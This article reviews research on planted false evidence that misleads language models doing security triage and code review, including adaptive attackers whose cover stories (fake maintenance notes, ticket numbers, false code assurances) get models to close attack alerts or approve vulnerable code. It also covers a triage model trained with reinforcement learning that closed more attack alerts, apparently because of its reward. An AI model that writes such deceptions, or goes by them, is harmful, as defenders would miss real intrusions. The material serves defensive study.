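# Planted false evidence in security investigations run by language models

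## How investigators use language models, and what an intruder can falsify

Planted false evidence is material that an intruder leaves in a computer system to mislead whoever investigates the break-in. Intruders backdate files, edit logs, give malicious programs the names of legitimate ones and leave clues that point to somebody else. Human investigators have faced such tricks for decades. They now also use language models to search and summarise records, suggest what happened and draft reports, and the same tricks can mislead the models.

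An *artifact* is any trace a computer leaves that an investigator can read, such as a file, a log record or an entry in the Windows registry. A *planted claim* is false evidence that asserts something but contains no instruction to its reader, such as a wrong file date or a note that a server was under maintenance. *Prompt injection* is text in the data a model reads that acts as an instruction to the model. Engineers have built many defences against prompt injection, but these do little against planted claims because of how they work.

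### From alert to report

Most investigations start with an alert. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, runs detection rules over incoming records, and a rule raises an alert when it matches a suspicious pattern. The rules are broad. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe a load of tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Analysts examine only some of the alerts and miss real incidents, so *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) gives the early steps of an investigation to language models.

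An investigation has five stages. In the first, *collection*, investigators copy disks, memory and logs. They compute a hash of each original, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, and then work on the copy. The hash can reveal changes made after collection, but not changes the intruder made before it.

*Triage* means deciding which alerts to investigate and which to close. Investigating an alert unnecessarily wastes an analyst's time, but wrongly closing one is much more serious because no one may look at it again. For the remaining alerts, investigators build a *timeline* by putting events from many artifacts in chronological order, such as a login from one log, a new file from the disk and a connection from the firewall. *Interpretation* means working out from that sequence who did what and why. Investigators then present their account in a *report* to managers, insurers,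 regulators or a court, most of whom will never see the artifacts. Early errors carry through to the later stages. If investigators accept a false date in the timeline, they will base their interpretation on it, and the report may no longer show where the date came from.

### What a model does in an investigation

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles by how much the model does on its own. As a query front end, the model turns an analyst's question into commands for existing forensic tools and returns their output. As a summariser, it condenses long artifacts such as chat logs and file listings and picks out items worth examining. As an interpreter, it reasons about content by linking accounts to people, putting events in order and suggesting what they mean. As an autonomous agent, it plans the investigation and carries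 it out through tool calls with little supervision.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents an autonomous agent that works in rounds. Suppose the question is whether a recording of network traffic contains a port scan, in which one machine tries many entry points on another. The model writes a plan and runs a traffic-analysis command. A separate step condenses the output into key points, which the model uses to plan its next command. After several rounds, it answers. The analyst who receives the answer may not have seen the recording or the commands' output, and the model may have worked from the key points rather than the full output.

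A model's permissions are separate from its role. Some deployments let it only read, while others let it write files, run programs or reach the network. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a deceived read-only model can produce only a wrong finding, whereas a model with wider permissions can also act on the investigator's own systems. The main danger of planted claims is the wrong finding, so tight permissions help but do not solve the problem. How much of the original evidence a person still looks at matters more. An analyst using a query front end usually reads what the tool returned, but one using an agent may know the case only through the model's account, and people tend to check automated results less closely than their own work.

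### How well models do when nobody is deceiving them

Several benchmarks from 2026 give a baseline. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases. They took 129 patterns from real incident records, replayed the attacks in dedicated cloud accounts, and added legitimate administrative activity that looks suspicious. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. According to operational data, human analysts recognise roughly 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, though on different cases and under time pressure.

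An agent can reach the right verdict by restating the alert, so Begimher and colleagues also counted how many facts it found that were not in the alert. Experts had listed the facts a thorough investigation should find, and the agent reportedly found 41.9% of them. That figure looks too high, because the results for the four types of attack range from 18.0% to 41.9%, and the overall average must be below the highest of them. Weighting each type by its number of cases gives about 34%. The agent did worst on malicious programs, because its only log source records requests to the cloud provider, not activity inside a machine.

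Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 25 incidents with 229 questions, drawn from exercises that train junior analysts. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25. Much of the gap arises because the questions depend on each other, so a model that fails to extract a malicious document from the traffic cannot answer anything else about that document. On the easier task of judging whether a single network alert was genuine, GPT-5 was right in 98 of 100 cases from one dataset. Both models date from 2025 and stronger ones have followed, but reconstructing an incident is still harder for models than triaging alerts. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 leading models on disk snapshots from 10 compromised cloud machines. The models reliably found problems that an alert had exposed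 but struggled with intrusions that had raised none, and no model fully detected and repaired the problems on any machine.

Triage looks harder when the model must decide what to search for. In ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, a model receives one alert and four days of searchable company logs, chooses its searches, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from attacks. Tsegai and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of April 2025, with five ways of organising its work: one pass with a few searches, step-by-step searching, a majority vote over three runs, self-review, and a list of checking questions. Every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The single pass was the cheapest and performed best. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

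About a third of the missed attacks came from investigations that retrieved no records at all. The step-by-step approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the model treated it as a reason to close the alert. Nobody had tampered with these logs, but an intruder can create empty results deliberately by deleting records. Judging by these results, a model organised in one of these ways would often then dismiss the attack.

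Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, that splits the work between roles. The strategist gathers evidence and commits to a written verdict. The adversary, which sees the evidence but not the strategist's reasoning, challenges that verdict. The judge makes the decision, and it may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was sufficiently complete. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five simpler approaches.

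The sample makes AIDA look somewhat better than it should. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in the sample, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of them without a model. AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording, which is better evidence because the attacks were more varied. The rule for dismissing alerts is worth copying regardless of these results, because it stops an absence of records from counting as an innocent explanation.

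All these scores come from tests on evidence that nobody falsified to fool the model. Jajodia and colleagues explicitly assume that the artifacts are intact and accessible, and Begimher and colleagues leave tests against an adversary to future work. The scores are therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast of how a model would perform when an intruder has tampered with the evidence.

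### What counts as anti-forensics

*Anti-forensics* is the deliberate destruction, hiding, alteration or fabrication of evidence to defeat an investigation. Researchers have never agreed on the wording of a definition. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) trace the main attempts in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey). Three date from 2006, including those by Rogers and Harris. Rogers listed data hiding, artifact wiping, trail obfuscation and attacks on the forensic process or its tools. Harris defined anti-forensics as any attempt to "compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence" to the forensic process, and named four methods: destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Conlan and colleagues refined Rogers's categories in 2016, and many later studies use their scheme.

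A log with a forged entry is fully available, but if the reader believes the forgery, the log has less of what Harris calls "usefulness" than an empty one.

Schneider and colleagues also stress intent. Encryption, deletion and log rotation all have ordinary uses, and they become anti-forensics only when somebody uses them to obstruct an investigation. An investigator can observe a gap in a log, but needs separate evidence to conclude that somebody made the gap to hide something.

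Research attention has moved towards fabrication. Schneider and colleagues reviewed 123 publications and found that falsification or manipulation of data was the most studied attack, with 42 papers. *SoK*, a similar survey by Okoye, Karim and colleagues, collected 938 mentions of techniques from 197 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Data fabrication had the most mentions, 146, of which 90 were from 2019 or later. The survey describes a shift from erasing evidence, which leaves suspicious gaps, to creating plausible false evidence. These counts measure what researchers write about, and 83 of the 197 studies concern images, video or audio, so the counts do not establish how common forged logs are in real break-ins.

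### Five techniques and three readers

The older schemes took for granted that the evidence would pass through software and then reach a person. Breitinger and colleagues revised them in October 2026 to take in language models. They follow one piece of evidence through the forensic process and ask at each step what an adversary can achieve, which yields five techniques:

| Technique | What happens to the evidence | Example |
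|---|---|---|
| Destruction | It is gone before anyone examines it | Secure deletion before seizure |
| Hiding | It exists, but the reader does not find it | Words stored as a picture, given to a text-only model |
| Obstruction | The reader finds it but cannot process all of it | More text than a model can take in at once |
| Modification | The reader processes it, and its content misleads | A false timestamp or an invented chat log |
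| Injection | The reader processes it, and its content takes over the reader's behaviour | Hidden text ordering a model to ignore a file |

Planted claims fall under modification, a technique in which Breitinger and colleagues also include genuine evidence placed in a misleading context, such as a real receipt left to support a false alibi.

The label depends on the reader, which can be a deterministic tool, a human examiner or a model. Deterministic tools, such as the programs that extract text and dates from files, follow fixed rules. Human examiners interpret and judge. Models do some of both, without the guarantees of either. The three do not see the same things, and Breitinger and colleagues call such a difference a *perception gap*. For example, white text on a white page is invisible to a person who opens the document, but a model that receives the extracted text can read it. Words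 inside a picture are visible to a person but not to a model, unless the model can process images.

A subtler problem arises when a reader can see the false detail but has nothing to compare it with. For example, the coordinates stored in a photograph may look plausible until somebody notices that the scene shows a different place. Checking the detail against other evidence is enough to solve this problem, whereas a reader that cannot process the material at all needs a new capability, such as text recognition for images.

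In one demonstration, the researchers put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note in which they wrote that the animals were triceratopses and told the reader to discard the earlier label. A small model running on a local computer, connected to forensic software that returned every file as text, reported that the case contained no rhinoceros pictures. A human examiner would have seen the error immediately. After the researchers gave the model access to the images, it identified the note as contradicting them. The original result comes from a single run. The note also combined a false statement with an instruction, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that the material a model's tools return limits how well the model can interpret evidence.

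### Why injection detectors stay silent on a planted claim

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish modification from injection by effect, so that modification works if the reader believes a claim and injection works if the reader obeys an instruction. The same sentence can do either. A person who finds a note that a file "has been verified irrelevant" takes it as a statement to check, while a model may treat it as an instruction to skip the file. Models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and nobody can reliably predict from the wording alone how a given model will treat such a sentence.

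Defences against prompt injection mainly try to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sorts them into three families. Some train the model to ignore instructions that appear in data. Others keep untrusted data away from the component that plans actions. The third family is detectors, which are the easiest to add. They sit between the tools and the agent and block outputs that seem to contain an injection.

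Defenses against planted instructions do not protect against a false file date. A model trained to ignore instructions in a log must still weigh the log's contents as evidence. Keeping the log away from the planning component can stop planted text from determining the next command, but some component must still read the log to reach a finding. The detector DataSentinel gives a model a separate instruction along with the suspect data and raises an alarm if the data divert the model from that instruction. A timestamp that reads 2021 instead of 2026 does not divert the model, so by design the detector does not flag it.

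Making a detector more sensitive would not help. Detectors already struggle with the attacks they are built for. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports tests in which detectors at their default settings caught many injected outputs but also flagged a fifth of the harmless ones. With thresholds strict enough to make false alarms rare, they missed almost every injection. Planted claims are even harder to detect. To flag a false date, a detector would need to know the true one, which is what the investigation is trying to establish. Investigators also cannot rely on the model to be sceptical unprompted, because *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated supporting evidence sharply reduced models' ability to reject false statements.

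### How much of the evidence an intruder controls

An intruder can mislead investigators without altering any records. Many records contain an *attacker-writable field*, a part whose content the intruder chooses, such as a file path, a command line, or the justification typed into a request form. A logging system that works correctly copies that content exactly, so a genuine record can contain a false statement.

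Falsifying the records themselves requires more of an attacker. In *SoK*, a survey of intrusion detection on individual machines, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) distinguish four capabilities an attacker may have over evidence.

1. The intruder can change file metadata only, such as the dates attached to a file. A log kept elsewhere may still hold the time of the change.
2. The intruder can delete or delay individual records. Neighbouring records, or another system's record of the same event, may survive.
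3. The intruder controls one logger or one whole host. Nothing from that source can then vouch for anything else from it, and the investigator needs a source outside it.
4. The intruder controls all sensors. Records alone can no longer establish that an event nobody otherwise observed took place.

These serve as four levels of control, though Heinzl and Nissl warn that the capabilities overlap and do not form a strict ranking. An intruder who controls a host can usually also change file dates and remove records there. The list helps investigators make an assumption explicit. A finding such as "the data left at 02:00" holds only if the intruder could not forge every record behind it, and the investigator should be able to say which capabilities that forgery would require.

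Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on detectors that trace how processes, files and connections on a machine affect one another. In 28 of them, the designers either trusted the evidence or ruled tampering out of scope, and none stated which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. Heinzl and Nissl also point out that the absence of a login record doesn't show that no login occurred unless there is reason to think the log is complete. The same reasoning applies to the empty searches in ALERT-BENCH.

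### An example case

The following intrusion is invented. It serves as the worked example from here on, and all times refer to 3 June 2026.

| Time | What the investigators have | What may be false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| 00:52 | A remote login to a company server | Whether the account's owner was the person using it |
| 01:10–03:10 | No entries in the server's log | The events of two hours |
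| 01:42 | A program created on the server, with a file date in 2021 | The date |
| No time fixed | A scheduled task with a name like a backup job's, citing a change ticket | The purpose of the task and its approval |
| 01:55–02:50 | 41 GB sent out of the network, seen only by a router | What the data were, and who sent them |
| 07:30 | A ransom note | The motive |
| No time fixed | Text strings in the program that are typical of another group | The author |

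Taken at face value, these artifacts support a coherent account in which a program that had been on the server since 2021 was unrelated to the night's events, an approved backup job caused the large transfer, the log had a fault, and a known group demanded money in the morning. A model asked for a summary could write that account and cite a source for nearly every sentence.

The same artifacts also fit a theft. In that case, the intruder logged in at 00:52, silenced or emptied the log, installed the program at 01:42 and changed its recorded date (*timestomping*). The intruder also disguised a malicious task as a backup (*masquerading*), and an attacker can write both the task's name and its ticket reference. The ransom note would be *pseudo-ransomware*, an attack meant to destroy or distract but presented as extortion. The strings would be a *false flag*, evidence planted to make one group's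 operation look like another's.

The table contains no instructions, so an injection detector would not flag any of it. The level of control each change requires is a better place to start. Changing the date requires access to file metadata, while creating the gap requires control over individual records or the logger. An intruder confined to the server could have done both, but could not have edited the router's record of 41 GB. That record only establishes that data left the network, and the intruder still chose what to send.

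## How language models respond to false evidence

Researchers have tested how models respond to false evidence mainly in two settings, alert triage and code review. In code review, a model looks for security flaws in a program whose comments or descriptions state that there are none. This differs from investigating a break-in, but the effect of the false claim is easier to measure, because researchers know which programs contain a flaw and can change the claim without changing anything else.

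### Triage in a simulated company

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. It has 200 employees and 35 log sources, which produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack and legitimate activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage. The simulator records which events belong to an attack, so every decision can be scored.

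Detection rules and statistical baselines first turn events into signals, and a fusion step combines the signals about one person, device or service into an alert with a risk score. If the current risk is *r* and a new signal has weight *w*, the new risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signals of weight 0.5 therefore give a risk of 0.75, and several weak signals can together produce a high risk score. The model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role and usual working hours. Its instructions are to treat every field as untrusted data. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

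In a two-day run, the fusion step detected 39 of 73 attacks. Canale passed the alerts to two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the much stronger Gemini 4. Both cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about three. But flash-lite also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 for 12 (31%), so analysts would never have seen those attacks.

Canale counts lost attacks separately from closed alerts because one attack can raise several alerts. Closing one of them does little harm if another still reaches an analyst. A team that tracks only how many alerts its model closes cannot tell whether any alert from an attack still reached an analyst.

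Deception explains very little of the loss. The logs in this run contained some planted instructions, but a separate test showed that such text had almost no effect. The 31–44% is better read as the models' ordinary error rate on attacks that resemble legitimate work, before an intruder tailors anything to the models.

The models never cited an event that was missing from the records. When the alert concerned a real attack, most of the events they cited (56% for flash-lite, 68% for Gemini 4) belonged to that attack. The models often had the right records but drew the wrong conclusion. An investigator who only confirms that each cited record exists would not catch this mistake.

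The results also depended on what information the model had. Without the background on people and devices, the share of all attacks that flash-lite passed on to analysts fell from 30% to 21%. Letting it run its own searches raised that share to 47%, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Searching helped Gemini 4 less, raising its share from 37% to 41% and its false alarms from 3.3 to 9.3 a day.

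### Planted instructions and cover stories

Canale ran the same attacks with and without planted instructions to measure their effect. The planted text told the model to classify the activity as harmless or to ignore its earlier instructions, or it imitated a tool's output. Even when this text filled every field the attacker could write to in the attack's own events, flash-lite closed only one case because of it, and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated some of these cases as more suspicious.

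Other systems have resisted planted instructions less well. Canale cites LogInject, a study in which instructions planted in log fields succeeded up to 88% of the time. Resistance therefore depends on the model and its setup, so investigators cannot assume that a given model will resist.

Canale then tested an adaptive attacker. A second model, also flash-lite, wrote text for the attacker-writable fields of each attack. After each attempt, it received only the triage model's verdict and could try again. An attempt succeeded if the triage model closed the case.

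Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 eligible cases before the attacker had written anything. Of the remaining 27, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt, 37% within four and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases before any attack. The attacker got four of the other 24 (17%) closed at the first attempt and no more in the next three. Gemini 4 was clearly harder to deceive, but the numbers are small, and Canale stopped after the fourth attempt to limit the cost. A stronger attacking model might also have written better stories.

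The successful texts were planted claims that the activity was authorised debugging for an urgent repair, a routine health check, automated testing, or maintenance that followed an established procedure and that the security team already knew about. Several included a ticket number. The instruction to treat every field as data did not help, because the texts contained no orders and the model treated their claims as accurate data.

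Most attempts failed, and they often left the attacker worse off. The triage model classified the case as malicious after 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4. An intruder who experiments on a live system therefore risks drawing attention, and Canale suggests using repeated attempts as a detection signal.

Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product ships the same prompts and workflows to all its customers. An intruder who correctly guesses which product the investigators use may be able to buy a copy of the same version and test false evidence on it in private.

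Stories written for one model also work on others to some extent, but they are much less effective when the attacker cannot tailor them to the model that will read them. Canale replayed the attacker's stories against a small open model trained for triage. The model closed 28% of the cases without a story and 36–40% with stories written for the two Gemini models. A version with further training closed 15% without a story and 13–21% with one.

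### Limiting what the model may close

Because the model's judgement was unreliable, Canale limited its authority with fixed rules. In the simplest version, the model can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. This rule recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had erased, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. It also reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% against flash-lite and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4.

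The full pipeline goes further, in three ways:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, go directly to analysts.
2. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model sees the remaining alerts and can close one only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

The pipeline also improves the model's input by spreading risk between connected identities in its fusion step. For example, a signal about a laptop also raises the risk assigned to its owner, so one attack tends to produce alerts in several places.

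Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks. The detection stage found 127 of them, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on the verdict, and Gemini 4 let all of them through to analysts while reducing false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

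The same redundancy stopped the adaptive attacker. Eight of the 25 exposed attacks had a field the attacker could write. The attacker targeted seven, with four rounds of feedback, and erased none. In two cases its story led Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert remained that the attacker could not alter. Gemini 4 had earlier kept the eighth case open, but closed it when Canale scored it again without any added text. The model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so a single successful run does not guarantee the same result next time.

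Results were worse on new data. Canale generated three more simulated periods after fixing the design. The detection stage found 128 attacks, 23 of which were left to the model's judgement, and Gemini 4 erased four of those 23. Over all six periods, it erased 4 of the 48 attacks left to its judgement, or about 8%. The policy reduces the damage from a wrong reading mainly by leaving the model fewer attacks to judge.

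The quality of the model still matters for those few. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small trained model under the same policy, the small model erased 15 of the first 25 exposed attacks. It reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because all its training examples used that value, so the confidence threshold never stopped it. A model's stated confidence is a useful safeguard only if someone has checked that it varies with accuracy.

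Training can also make a model more likely to close alerts. Canale trained the small model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. The reward for sending an alert for review was +0.5 if it was an attack and 0 if it was a false alarm. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing and 0.5*p* for review, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4. Across six runs, the trained model closed 43–86% of alerts from attack types missing from its training, compared with 36% before. Canale treats the reward as a possible explanation, but making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large had mixed results, so the cause is still uncertain.

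These experiments favour the defenders in some respects. The simulated company records every layer of its systems and can link every account to its devices, which few real organisations can do. The pipeline detected 113 of 128 familiar attacks but only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had held back when tuning the rules, and no triage policy can recover an attack that never raised an alert.

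### False assurances in code review

Experiments on code review give much higher success rates for false claims, and also one result close to zero.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports the highest rates, from attacks on four systems that use language models to find security flaws. An attacking model first wrote working code containing a null-pointer dereference, a flaw in which a program uses a memory address that may be empty. The detection system examined the code and explained why it was unsafe. The attacking model then identified the assumption behind that explanation and wrote comments asserting the opposite, in ten styles. If none changed the verdict, the attacking model read the system's new explanations and revised the comments, for up to five rounds.

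Comments do not affect how a program runs, so the flaws remained. Before the attack, the four systems each detected between 105 and 115 of 125 flaws. The comments reversed 91.2% of those correct verdicts for the most resistant system and 100% for the least resistant. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 60 attempts on a flaw worked.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried one fixed comment, which stated that the pointer was not null. It named the right pointer and appeared directly above the flaw, but it reversed only 2.6–17.3% of correct verdicts. The systems often dismissed it as documentation.

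The form of the false evidence also affected how often it succeeded. Comments written as a step-by-step security analysis eventually succeeded in 81.1% of cases, invented reports from analysis tools in 70–74%, and a plain note in 68.7%. An invented log of passed tests succeeded in only 46.4%, partly because one system reasoned that tests might not cover unusual inputs.

The system that failed every time uses a debate in which one agent looks for flaws in the code, another defends it, and a board decides. In some of the successful attacks, the defending agent convinced the board by citing the planted comment as a guarantee of the design. This matters for AIDA, the triage system with competing roles described earlier, because AIDA can dismiss an alert when there is evidence of a harmless cause, and a cover story is meant to supply that evidence.

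In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They wrote code changes that undid the repairs of 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects. Each change came with a description of its purpose, as proposed changes normally do. The tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes when the description was neutral.

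Descriptions built from fixed templates, which claimed that an expert had written the code or that it was correct, improved the attacker's result in only one of 264 tests, and that success did not recur in any of five repeat reviews. The descriptions sometimes backfired, as when one reviewer remarked that real security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in a comment.

The researchers then had a model write persuasive descriptions specific to each change and revise them after every rejection. The tools eventually accepted 32 of the 33 changes. They had already accepted four of these with a neutral description, so the persuasive descriptions account for 28 of the 29 changes the tools had previously rejected. When the researchers repeated each successful review five times, Claude Code accepted the change in 76% of the repeats and CodeRabbit in 66%. The one change that never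 passed contained a function that runs text as code, which CodeRabbit flagged every time regardless of the description.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied false reports from static analysis, in which software examines a program without running it. They gave models pairs of real functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, with notes about the checks in the code. Some notes were true, while others gave a *false assurance* that a missing check existed or a *false alarm* that an existing check was missing. The models could disprove most of the false notes by reading the function.

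False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect. With them, the model correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions, up from 67%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

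Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, so a false alarm can hardly push them further. To allow for this, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

- assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for repaired functions
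- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

A positive asymmetry means that false assurances persuade models more than false alarms do. Liu and Gao developed the measure on four model configurations, fixed their prediction, and then tested it on seven new models. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models.

This is a problem for investigators because many planted claims are reassurances. A backdated file, a backup job's name and a maintenance note all suggest there is nothing to investigate. If models treat such evidence the way Liu and Gao's models treated assurances about code, they will give the least scrutiny to the claims most useful to an intruder. None of these studies tested this directly on file dates or deleted logs.

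Thornton's *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) reached a very different result. It tested eight leading models on 100 code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, using eight comment strategies that included false claims of authority and misleading technical explanations. Across 9,366 trials, the comments had small, statistically insignificant effects on detection. With only 100 samples, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it found nothing like the success rates in *ALIBI*.

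### Why the results conflict

Most of the difference seems to come from whether the attacker adapts. The best evidence is from studies that tried fixed and adapted attacks on the same systems. In *ALIBI*, fixed comments reversed at most 17.3% of verdicts, while adapted ones reversed more than 90%. Fixed templates had no lasting success against Claude Code and CodeRabbit, but revised descriptions almost always succeeded. Thornton's comment strategies were designed in advance, and their small effects fit this pattern.

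Adaptive attackers benefit from learning what the reviewer objected to, not just from making repeated attempts. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried resubmitting rejected changes and, separately, generating new descriptions without using the reviewer's feedback. With the same number of reviews, neither method worked nearly as well as revising in response to feedback.

Specific false evidence is more persuasive even before any revision. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment, a plain note written in response to the system's own explanation succeeded 32% of the time in the first round, well above the rates for the fixed comment. Both named the relevant part of the code, but only the note addressed the reason for the verdict. Similarly, the descriptions that persuaded the review tools contained arguments about the particular change rather than appeals to authority.

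An intruder who never sees the defenders' model at work has to rely on a first attempt. The most relevant figures for this case are the 22% and 17% from Canale's triage test. In the review experiment, 15 of 33 changes passed with the first persuasive description, though up to four of those would have passed anyway. An intruder can also write a specific story without knowing anything about the model, by taking details from the organisation's tickets, job names and procedures.

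Model strength explains some of the remaining difference. Alexopoulos and colleagues asked six models to examine 247 vulnerable files and the 250 repaired versions, first with a neutral request and then with a claim that the code was free of the flaw.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral request | Vulnerable files flagged, told the code is secure | Repaired files flagged, neutral request |
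|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% |

Opus 4.5's answers barely changed, while GPT-4o-mini reversed almost all of its answers. But the models also flagged most of the repaired files, as the last column shows. Some of those flags pointed to other real flaws, but most of the ones the researchers checked by hand were wrong. High detection under the neutral request therefore reflects a tendency to flag files more than an ability to find the flaw. The false claim was also in the request itself, which a model has more reason to rely on than a comment in the code.

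*Adversarial deception*, a study of misleading comments in malicious code by the security company Cloudflare, also found that small numbers of comments had little effect on one leading model, while a weaker model detected less malicious code with every variant. Reassuring comments misled models most when they made up a tiny fraction of the file. Some of these results may reflect planted instructions as well as false claims, so they are only weak evidence that stronger models resist false evidence better.

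Stronger models have still been fooled by attackers who adapt. The Claude 4.5 models that resisted blunt assurances in the table also powered the Claude Code reviews, where revised descriptions succeeded in all 17 cases. *ALIBI* tested systems that used older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so its rates of 91–100% may overstate the risk for current models. Gemini 4's triage results are better evidence about a recent model, and they show a lower but still substantial risk.

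It also matters whether the model can check a claim. The successful comments in *ALIBI* usually referred to something outside the visible code, such as a guarantee made by another part of the program. The system could not disprove them, and it decided in the attacker's favour. Similarly, a model cannot check a ticket number in a log record if it has no access to the ticket system. In the earlier rhinoceros experiment by Breitinger and colleagues, access to the photographs reversed the model's answer, although the planted note also contained an instruction.

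A model can fail to dispute false evidence even when it has the information to disprove it. The functions in Liu and Gao's study contained what the models needed to disprove most false assurances, but deepseek-chat disputed false assurances in only 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for false alarms. Liu and Gao suggest that a report of a missing check prompts a search, while a report that the check exists gives the model a reason to stop looking. This explanation fits the answers they read, but the experiment does not prove it.

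False evidence also misleads models that carry out attacks. In a November 2026 study of honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract intruders, attacking agents reported a planted value as genuine in 30 of 110 runs. Attacking and defending agents share the weakness of accepting a value because the system they are examining returned it. The rate does not apply to defenders, because a honeypot's designer controls everything the agent sees, whereas an intruder in a company's network usually controls only part of the evidence.

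### Getting a model to check a claim

Models can refute many false claims when checking is their only task. Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same notes in a separate call and asked it to compare each one with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances. However, it also wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings about missing protections. A checking step can therefore remove false assurances, but it may also discard true warnings.

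Warning the model within the original task was much less reliable. Wu and Nita-Rotaru instructed their systems to treat all comments as untrusted and rely only on the code. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in 93.8–99.0% of cases against three of the four systems, and in 42.3% against the fourth. The models often repeated the instruction and then adopted the false claim later in their reasoning.

Liu and Gao raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions from 64% to 82% in their first test by presenting each assurance as a claim to verify. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. A team that improves its prompt on a handful of past incidents could easily overestimate the gain, so it should test the final version on cases it has not used before.

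Checking the notes separately from making the judgement worked better. In Liu and Gao's final test, one call checked each note, and a second made the judgement with the refuted notes marked. When the notes gave false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Another model, qwen-plus, gained only six points, which could have been chance. In an earlier comparison, removing the refuted notes helped less than showing that the code contradicted them.

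Wu and Nita-Rotaru had the model first analyse the code without its comments, in a separate call. This stopped every attack on one system and cut the attack success rate to about half on two others. On the debating system, the rate remained at 96.2% because later agents overturned the initial analysis. An independent first reading helps only if the model cannot easily replace it after seeing the planted claim.

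Removing the untrusted text gave the most consistent protection. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a filter that deleted unverifiable comments. It let through fewer than 3% of the attacks, but they tested it only with comments written before the filter was in place. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed descriptions, commit messages and comments, the review tools again rejected all 28 changes that persuasive text had got past them.

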